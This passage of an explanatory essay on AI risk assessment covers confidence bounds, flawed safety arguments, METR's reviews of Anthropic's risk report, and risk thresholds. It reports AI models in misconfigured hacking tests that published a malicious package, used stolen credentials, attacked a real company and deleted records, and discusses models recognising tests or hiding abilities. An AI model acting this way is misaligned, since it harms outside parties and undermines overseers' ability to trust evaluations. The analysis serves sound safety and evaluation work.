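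Finally, the agent in use must be the one that the firm tested. After an update to the underlying model, strictly speaking, none of the earlier tasks count, and the firm's bound returns to 100%. The firm can still use some of the old evidence if it can justify a claim that the new agent is no worse. Suppose it has 95% Bayesian confidence that the old agent's rate was below 3 in 10,000, and 90% confidence that the new agent is no worse. It can then be at least 85% confident that the new agent's rate is below 3 in 10,000. The firm needs separate evidence for the 90%, such as results from running both versions on the same difficult tasks.

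## Allowing for mistakes in the assessment

A 95% upper bound allows for luck in testing, but not for errors in the reasoning. Suppose the accounting firm removes its agent's permission to delete archives, and a security consultant then calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of losing an archive in the next year. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the consultant has left out the chance that somebody changed the wrong permission, which is far higher than one in a billion.

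### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include such mistakes. Anyone who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The full probability also covers the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

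In their example, a safety report gives a probability of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and even then disaster would be unlikely, at 1 in 1,000. The total is

999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = about 1 in 1,000,000,

which is a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so calculating the original number more precisely would make no difference. The same two probabilities hardly affect a higher estimate:

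| Estimate if the argument is sound | Estimate after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The stakes also have to be high. For a $20 million archive, the change in probability from one in a billion to one in a million raises the expected loss from 2 cents to $20, which no firm would worry about. For a disaster that would kill a billion people, the same change raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1,000.

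If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, it is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because practically any other value would be higher. Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument for a moderate estimate could just as easily have overstated the risk.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Some people feared that collisions might produce a black hole, or hypothetical "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and stars have survived them. For RHIC, they used this argument to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per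 year.

That argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The argument did contain a flaw that the experts had missed. Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Correcting for this did not make the risk look any higher, and they put it below 1 in a trillion per year.

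For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of expected deaths society might accept. A disaster would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for such a low figure and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

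Michelangelo Mangano, one of that report's two authors, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a figure holds only if the physics is right. The LHC has since run for years without disaster, but a collider with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster would most probably have done the same.

### Where the two new probabilities come from

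The formula itself is hard to dispute because it follows from the axioms of probability. Its weakness is that assessors must make three difficult estimates instead of one.

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical research, which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. But a major safety report probably gets more checking than an ordinary paper, and a flaw can justify a retraction without changing the conclusion that matters.

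An assessor can do better by considering three sources of error separately:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. In hospitals, where such slips can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
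- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. In the example above they supposed 1 in 1,000. With 1 in a million instead, the total would be 2 in a billion, barely different from the original report's estimate. A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, as the RHIC case suggests. The sensible value is the probability an informed person would assign if they had never seen the argument. Such people could disagree by many orders of magnitude about exotic physics.

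The question is easier for an ordinary safeguard, because the assessor can recalculate the risk without it. If the firm's change of permissions did not work, the original archive pathway applies, with 0.2 lost archives a year and an 18% chance of losing at least one. The agent has no track record, but the firm can estimate the chance of a flaw by checking its own past claims. If its staff check 20 earlier statements about what various accounts cannot do and find one that was false, the chance of losing an archive is about 5% × 18% = 0.9% a year, and the expected cost is 5% × $4 million = $200,000, not 2 cents. At 95% confidence, the true rate of false claims could be as high as 22%, which would bring the expected cost to nearly $900,000.

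These numbers are rough, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough numbers are unavoidable when someone has to decide anyway. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

Ord and colleagues also argue that the method would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They then apply the method to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about 1 in 10 million.

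### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Assessments of AI models rarely include a probability to put into the formula. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues from eight main claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. Three of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

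Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

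Doubt about the assessment matters even if its rating is correct. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and uses methods that give a "low" rating to 95% of safe models but also to 60% of dangerous ones. After a "low" rating, the assessor's estimate should fall only to 6.6%. If the methods gave that rating to only 5% of dangerous models, it should fall to 0.6%. Anthropic acknowledges that it could miss a problem because its models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, or might change suddenly as they get larger.

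METR's reason for agreeing with the rating will also weaken as models improve, and it is difficult to verify even now. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of the same report, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

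### When isolated tests were connected to the internet

Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and rely on isolation to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models were wrongly believed to be isolated. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target in hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

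Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

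The failures were rare enough that a casual check would probably have missed them. TechSpot reported that Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six.

The investigation relied on false assumptions too. Anthropic later explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The same partner had built all four exercises, so one error invalidated many tests that might have looked like separate evidence of safe isolation.

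Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then backed away from that claim. After experiments with edited transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

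The experiments provide a rare measurement of the second unknown in Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance of harm once an assumption has failed. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An assessor who expected the model to behave well if isolation failed would have been badly wrong. Anthropic's audits before release did not detect this behavior because they never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no legitimate solution.

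Two related incidents had different causes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was isolated, while the testers in AISI's test of Mythos 5 had deliberately provided internet access. A closer parallel is a gap in the filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that it retroactively changed a previous risk rating.

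### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies build this kind of mistake into their safety policies. They examined policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated March 2025 or earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay in a series that presents the views of its named writers, not of MIRI as a whole.

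Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then act as if the list were complete. Mature industries assume that they have probably missed something important. The AI companies made little or no allowance for tests that fail to detect a dangerous ability, and none had a process for estimating the probability of known and unknown dangers. Collman and colleagues illustrate this by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they would insert "we assess to" before "pose".

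Collman and colleagues also found Anthropic inconsistent. The company promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. They would have accepted an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some percentage. They ask companies to publish their estimate of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the risk they are willing to accept.

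The best reply is that a number without evidence can be more misleading than no number. Readers may treat a guess of 2% as a measurement, and such guesses can diverge widely, as the example of exotic physics shows. A policy also only sets out a procedure, and companies can state their uncertainty in the assessments that follow. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it listed the limitations of its argument and obtained outside reviews.

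This reply answers part of the charge, since Anthropic plainly recognises that it could be wrong. But "low" has no fixed meaning, so readers cannot tell whether it includes the chance of a mistake, or how large that chance would have to be to change the decision. A wide range, such as 0.1% to 5%, would show both the estimate and how uncertain it is. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute any published numbers, and consider that a benefit. They also believe that extinction from advanced AI is likely, but a reader can reject that belief and still want to know how often a company's tests miss a dangerous ability.

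### Independent review

An outside reviewer can find errors that the original assessors overlooked or had reasons not to look for. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

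Reviewers can also compare what a company publishes with what it believes. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version and thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

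Reviewers cannot catch mistakes in evidence they do not see, and outsiders may be unable to check the reviewers' work. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing but could have vetoed publication. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

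Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. Gyges notes that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. METR's published disagreements suggest that it can still find and report errors, but it cannot make Anthropic act on them, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

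### Separate lines of evidence

If two arguments are independent, both have to be flawed before the conclusion loses its support. The LHC report on black holes used three: that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably not lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

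The benefit of using several arguments depends on them having different weaknesses. Suppose the firm has two arguments that its archives are safe, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail 1 time in 10,000. If each argument's 1 in 100 chance instead includes a 1 in 500 chance of a mistake that would ruin both, they both fail about 1 time in 480. The firm's test of 10,000 tasks and its trial deletions could share such a mistake if both used the same wrongly configured copy of the storage system. A contractor's attempt to restore archives from backups kept elsewhere would give more independent evidence.

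### A list of assumptions with a test for each

Many false assumptions are easy to disprove once somebody writes them down. The firm's list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment cannot reach live files | Try to open a live file and an outside website from inside it | A route that the tester did not try |
| The agent can no longer delete archives | Try to delete a dummy archive from the agent's account | A password that gives the agent another account |
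| The filter for suspicious instructions covers all staff | Send a harmless trigger from every type of account | An account type that someone adds later |
| The agent behaves in tests as it does at work | Compare its actions on similar tasks in both settings | Behaviour that needs an unusual situation |

The firm should repeat these tests after every change, starting with the assumptions that would do the most damage if they were wrong. Trying to load a website from inside the hacking exercises, for example, could have revealed the internet connection before any model used it. The firm cannot test assumptions it does not know it is making, but a team of devil's advocates appointed to try to show that the risk is high, as Ord and colleagues suggest, may reveal some of them.

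### A floor below which no estimate is reported

The last remedy prevents an assessor from reporting a lower risk than the quality of the argument can support, though it catches no mistakes. The lowest risk the assessor should report is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of harm if it is. For the firm's archives, this floor is the 0.9% a year calculated earlier, so the consultant should not report a risk of one in a billion. If, after a test of the agent's account, the chance that the old permission remains is only 1 in 1,000, the floor falls to about 0.02%.

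A single floor for every kind of risk would be a mistake. As Ord and colleagues point out, people could not run lotteries if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. A lottery's mechanism is simple and anyone can check it, unlike the behaviour of a new AI agent. It is also better to apply the floor to the assessment as a whole than to each hazard separately, because 1,000 far-fetched hazards at one in a million each would add up to 0.1%. The assessor should still show the unadjusted estimate beside the floor, since two versions of a system can both be at the floor even if one is much safer.

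## Comparing the estimate with the risk that can be accepted

To decide whether to use a system, an organisation needs an estimate of its risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable, preferably set before anyone has seen the estimate. This limit, called a risk threshold, is the level above which the organisation may not develop or use the system as planned. NIST advises organisations to cease work when a risk is "unacceptable", but leaves each one to choose its own threshold.

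### Setting a threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators in other industries mainly choose thresholds by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying limits from elsewhere, or weighing costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied their limits, and many limit one person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. They agree much less on limits for accidents that could kill many people.

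| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | The death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable below 1 in a million |
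| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10, 100 or 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion a year |

The British and Swiss limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so anyone who wants to copy an existing threshold has to choose which country's to use. The Dutch rule is especially strict about large accidents, since one that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer. If a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

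Setting a threshold also means defining the harms and the period it covers. US rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the old ones. Applying 1 in 10,000 to each hazard would have roughly tripled the accepted risk.

For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, developers often measure marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that this baseline may be human performance, the developer's previous model or competitors' models, and warned that shifting it can hide growth in the total risk. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but the last model poses 2.6 times the original risk. A fixed baseline avoids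 this problem. Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The accounting firm needs at least two thresholds. Its clerks wrongly delete ordinary files in 2 of 10,000 tasks, and staff restore each file from a nightly backup for about $200. The firm already accepts this, so it decides that the agent may do no worse. Losing an archive is permanent and costs $20 million. The partners ask how large a risk of this the firm could bear without endangering its survival, and settle on a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing any archive. At 200,000 tasks a year, that is 1 in 200 million per task. Such a loss would also harm the firm's clients, so the partners should get their agreement to this threshold. Koessler and colleagues likewise argue that, for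 society as a whole, regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds when other people would bear the harm.

### Mean or upper bound

The firm then has to choose which number to compare with each threshold. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say that developers measuring how much a model helps attackers can check whether either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold, depending on the design of the assessment. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend collecting a larger sample.

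With the prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the agent's 10,000 clean tasks gave a mean failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 and a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000. If the threshold is 2 in 10,000, the agent passes when the mean is compared with it but fails when the bound is used. There is a 14% chance that the agent's true rate is above the threshold. Another 5,000 clean tasks would bring the bound down to 2 in 10,000, and the agent would then pass on either measure. The choice between the mean and the bound matters less when there are more failures. If the agent had made ten wrong deletions in the test, the mean would be 11 in 10,000 and the bound 17 in 10,000, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 3.

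The mean is the right estimate to use when losses are small, frequent and recoverable, because the total over a year will then be close to the expected total. It is also the right one for adding risks together. Suppose the firm tests for 20 independent harms and sees no failures in a separate set of 10,000 tasks for each. The means add up to 20 in 10,000. The upper bounds add up to 60 in 10,000, but the 95% upper bound on the total is only about 28 in 10,000, because the true rates are very unlikely to all be near their bounds at once.

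The upper bound is the right number to compare with the acceptable risk when a single event would be ruinous or irreversible, when other people would bear the loss, or when one fault could affect many users at once. In such cases, nobody can rely on good years to offset a bad one. The bound also depends somewhat less than the mean on the assessor's starting assumptions. Using the Jeffreys prior halves the firm's mean but lowers its bound by only about a third.

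The mean estimate of a risk can be higher than the 95% upper bound, and is then the more cautious number. In Ord and colleagues' example, the upper bound is one in a billion because the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument falls within the 5% that the bound ignores. The mean includes that chance and is about one in a million. For severe harms, an assessor should therefore require both numbers to be below the threshold.

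Nuclear regulators in the United States use the mean even though accidents can be catastrophic. NRC (1999), a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the agency's safety goals allow for uncertainty implicitly, by referring to the mean of the probability distribution. But the agency does not rely on these numbers alone. Its policy treats the safety goals as "goals" and not limits. Under an NRC guide, a plant that wants to change its approved design or procedures must also preserve several independent layers of protection and sufficient safety margins, and the more a decision relies on the numbers, the better the analysis must be. A developer that used the mean without these other requirements would be much less cautious than the nuclear industry.

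The estimate also depends on how the bound is calculated. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a model that answers only when a measure of its uncertainty is below a cut-off. The cut-off is the highest at which an upper bound on the error rate, not the observed rate, stays below the chosen risk. If no cut-off qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. The paper considers two bounds, Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding. For the firm's 10,000 clean tasks, the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact for this kind of count, gives the same 3 in 10,000 as before. The Hoeffding bound gives 122 in 10,000, about forty times as much.

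Assessors can also allow for uncertainty by lowering the threshold. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety buffers that match the measurement error in each field and grow with the severity of the risk. If the firm has already lowered a threshold to allow for uncertain estimates, comparing it with an upper bound would allow for the same uncertainty twice. The firm should record whether it has put the margin in the threshold or the estimate.

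### Thresholds proposed for advanced AI

AI developers rarely state a risk threshold as a probability and a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework used the terms "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk without defining either. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

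Outside proposals are often qualitative as well. Raman and colleagues would treat a model as intolerable if it were "substantially more useful" than existing sources to someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or if it could copy itself without permission. They suggest setting thresholds at a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave a margin before the increase becomes "severe". For models whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. Their examples of more precise thresholds leave the percentages as x and y. Caputo and colleagues give numbers only as an illustration, in which society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but reject a 5% chance.

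In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the differing thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common minimum standards.

| Risk | Proposed standard | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, using at most 100 million tokens | GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, and Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10 |
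| Biological weapons | None yet. A future standard might apply if AI doubled an attacker's chance of success | The necessary expert estimates do not exist |
| Automated AI research | A model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months | Progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times faster than the trend |

The cyber standard in the table is the lowest of several planned levels and applies when the lower bound on a model's completion rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues chose a lower bound so that the decision would not depend on one noisy result, but the Clopper-Pearson lower bound they use is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. The standard could also miss a dangerous model, because one that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is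 below 5%, testers would need 59 runs with no successes.

For biological weapons, they suggest the opposite approach. The standard would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in risk exceeded the limit, even if the best estimate were well below it. This suits a catastrophic harm better. But the simulation needs estimates of how much AI helps with the hardest steps, such as producing and spreading the agent, and nobody has published adequate ones.

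The standard for AI research reconciles two companies' policies. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling in the rate of progress, measured over a year, and OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both amount to an extra year of progress: (2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months. This standard would give warning of an acceleration only after it had happened.

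Anterola and colleagues also estimated the harm behind the cyber standard, calculating that public access to a model like Mythos Preview through its developer's servers would add about $68 billion a year in damage. To get below $1 billion, a figure they took from Californian law, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. These numbers depend on illustrative assumptions, and the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, not a year's total. The calculation also ignores any help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the estimated damage comes from simple attacks such as phishing, but even if defenders stopped all of them, about $18 billion a year would remain. The estimate therefore supports some restriction much more strongly than it supports any particular percentage.

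### The case against thresholds

Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds, but they think the main argument against them is that risk estimates are unreliable. A precise threshold is of little use if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Estimates are unreliable because of the lack of past incidents and because nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

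A threshold may even make estimates worse, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low ones. Suppose the true risk is three times the threshold, and 90% of honest estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true risk, with lognormal errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low. A single honest estimate would fall below the threshold about 22% of the time. If the company commissioned five independent, honest estimates and reported only the lowest, the model would pass about 70% of the time.

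Koessler and colleagues raise two more objections to thresholds. The first is that developers of a general-purpose technology cannot foresee all its effects or take responsibility for all of them, so somebody has to decide which effects count. The second is that setting a threshold requires moral judgements on which people disagree, such as how much to value future generations. Neither objection is a strong reason to do without thresholds, because a company that releases a model without setting one has still accepted some level of risk, and nobody else can see what that level is.

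Their answer to unreliable estimates is that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which abilities would push a model above it, and use those abilities as its capability thresholds. Tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. A company could also compare a risk estimate with the threshold directly, but exceeding it would lead to further tests or a report to the board or regulator, not automatically to a ban. To discourage companies from underestimating risk, regulators could check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have different assessors estimate each step of a harm pathway.

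This is a sensible compromise while estimates are poor, but it leaves companies a lot of freedom. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that seemed to allow too much risk if the capability had large benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimate. A company under pressure to release a model could usually find such a reason. The compromise would be stronger if exceeding a threshold had at least one automatic consequence, such as a review by someone with the power to stop the release. Even so, setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

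### The dispute over precaution

How strict a threshold should be depends partly on how cautious people should be when they have little evidence. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that they should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it exists. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each could have a terrible result. For example, the firm might reject the agent because it could destroy an archive, but a clerk could do that too.

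Critics also point out that a rule based only on the worst case leaves out the harm of delay. Caputo and colleagues agree that decisions should account for the benefits lost by holding a system back, but they found these even harder to measure than the risks. They recommend that thresholds focus on harm until people can compare the two properly. This is practical but not neutral, because it gives no weight to benefits that nobody can measure.

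Defenders reply that the principle applies only to a limited class of dangers. The 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a United Nations conference, applies it to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, proposes narrower conditions. It argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, would gain relatively little by taking the risk, and could suffer an unacceptable outcome if they took it. The bad outcomes must also be realistic.

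These conditions lead to different decisions for ordinary files and archives. Suppose the agent would save the firm $100,000 a year by deleting ordinary files. Even at the upper bound of 60 wrong deletions, restoring the files would cost only $12,000, so refusing to let the agent delete them would do more harm than good. Letting the agent delete archives too would save perhaps $30,000 in staff time but could destroy data worth $240 million. The gain is small, the loss would be permanent, and the firm has no reliable probability for two of the steps that lead to it. Precaution is therefore appropriate for the archives, and the firm can still use the agent for ordinary files.

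The dispute is harder to settle when delay could also cause irreversible harm, for example by holding back a model that might speed up the search for a treatment. Both options then have an unacceptable worst case, so decision-makers have to compare probabilities, even if they are rough. Ziosi and colleagues say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such decisions. One alternative they describe is robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures to find one that does reasonably well in most of them. Climate planners use it widely, but its value for advanced AI is largely untested.

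Raman and colleagues go further than Gardiner and see no benefit that could justify an intolerable risk. That may be right when a risk is clearly intolerable, but it does not help anyone decide where intolerable risk begins. For that, they also ask regulators for guidance on weighing risks against benefits.

### Writing the recommendation

An assessor should write the recommendation so that someone who was not involved can check it a year later. It should state the best estimate, both bounds, the assumptions behind them and the evidence that would change the conclusion. It should also name who decides and when they will review the decision. Ziosi and colleagues add that a risk register should record how the organisation identified each risk and keep earlier versions. These records help a reader notice if a threshold was changed after the results were known.

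The firm's entry covers both kinds of deletion, because the same test supports different decisions about them.

| | Deleting ordinary files | Deleting archives |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed use | 200,000 tasks a year without approval | 200,000 tasks a year without approval |
| Magnitude | $200 per file | $20 million per archive, $240 million at most |
| Threshold | 2 wrong deletions in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing any archive |
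| Best estimate | 1 in 10,000 tasks, or 20 a year | 18% chance a year of losing at least one |
| Lower bound | 1 in 100,000 tasks, or 2 a year | None established |
| Upper bound (95%) | 3 in 10,000 tasks, or 60 a year | Loss of all 12 archives |
| Number to compare | Mean, because staff can restore the files | Mean and upper bound, because the loss is permanent |
| Main assumptions | Test tasks resemble real work, and the nightly backup works | One in five wrongly deleted archives is unrecoverable |
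| Recommendation | Allow | Refuse, and have staff delete archives |
| Evidence that would change it | Four wrong deletions in the first 10,000 live tasks, or one failed restoration | Tested copies of every archive that the agent cannot reach |
| Who decides | The operations manager | The partners, after consulting clients |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or before any change of model, tools or permissions | 1 March 2027, or before any change of model, tools or permissions |

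The lower bound for ordinary files comes from one known fault. When a folder contains two files with the same name, the agent deletes the wrong one at least half the time, and 1 in 50,000 tasks involves such a folder. For archives, the upper bound is 60 wrong deletions a year. If staff cannot restore one in five of the deleted archives, the firm would lose 12, which is every archive the agent can reach.

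In the entry, the firm also specifies in advance that it would reverse the first decision after four wrong deletions in 10,000 live tasks. That would make four in 20,000 tasks overall and raise the mean to 2.5 in 10,000, above the threshold. No comparable amount of testing could reverse the second decision. The firm would need about 600 million clean tasks to lower the upper bound for archives to 1 in 200 million per task, so it should look for a safeguard instead.

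Refusing permission does not reduce the risk to zero, because the old permission might still be in place and an archive could be lost anyway. The firm earlier estimated the chance of this at about 0.02% a year, after testing the agent's account. That is below the 0.1% threshold, but it is only a best estimate, so the firm needs a separate entry with an upper bound for the agent without the permission. Someone other than the manager who wants to use the agent should make these estimates.

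### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. According to Koessler and colleagues' summary, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under the Code, signatories are to define measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, but they largely choose for themselves what level is acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect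 AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

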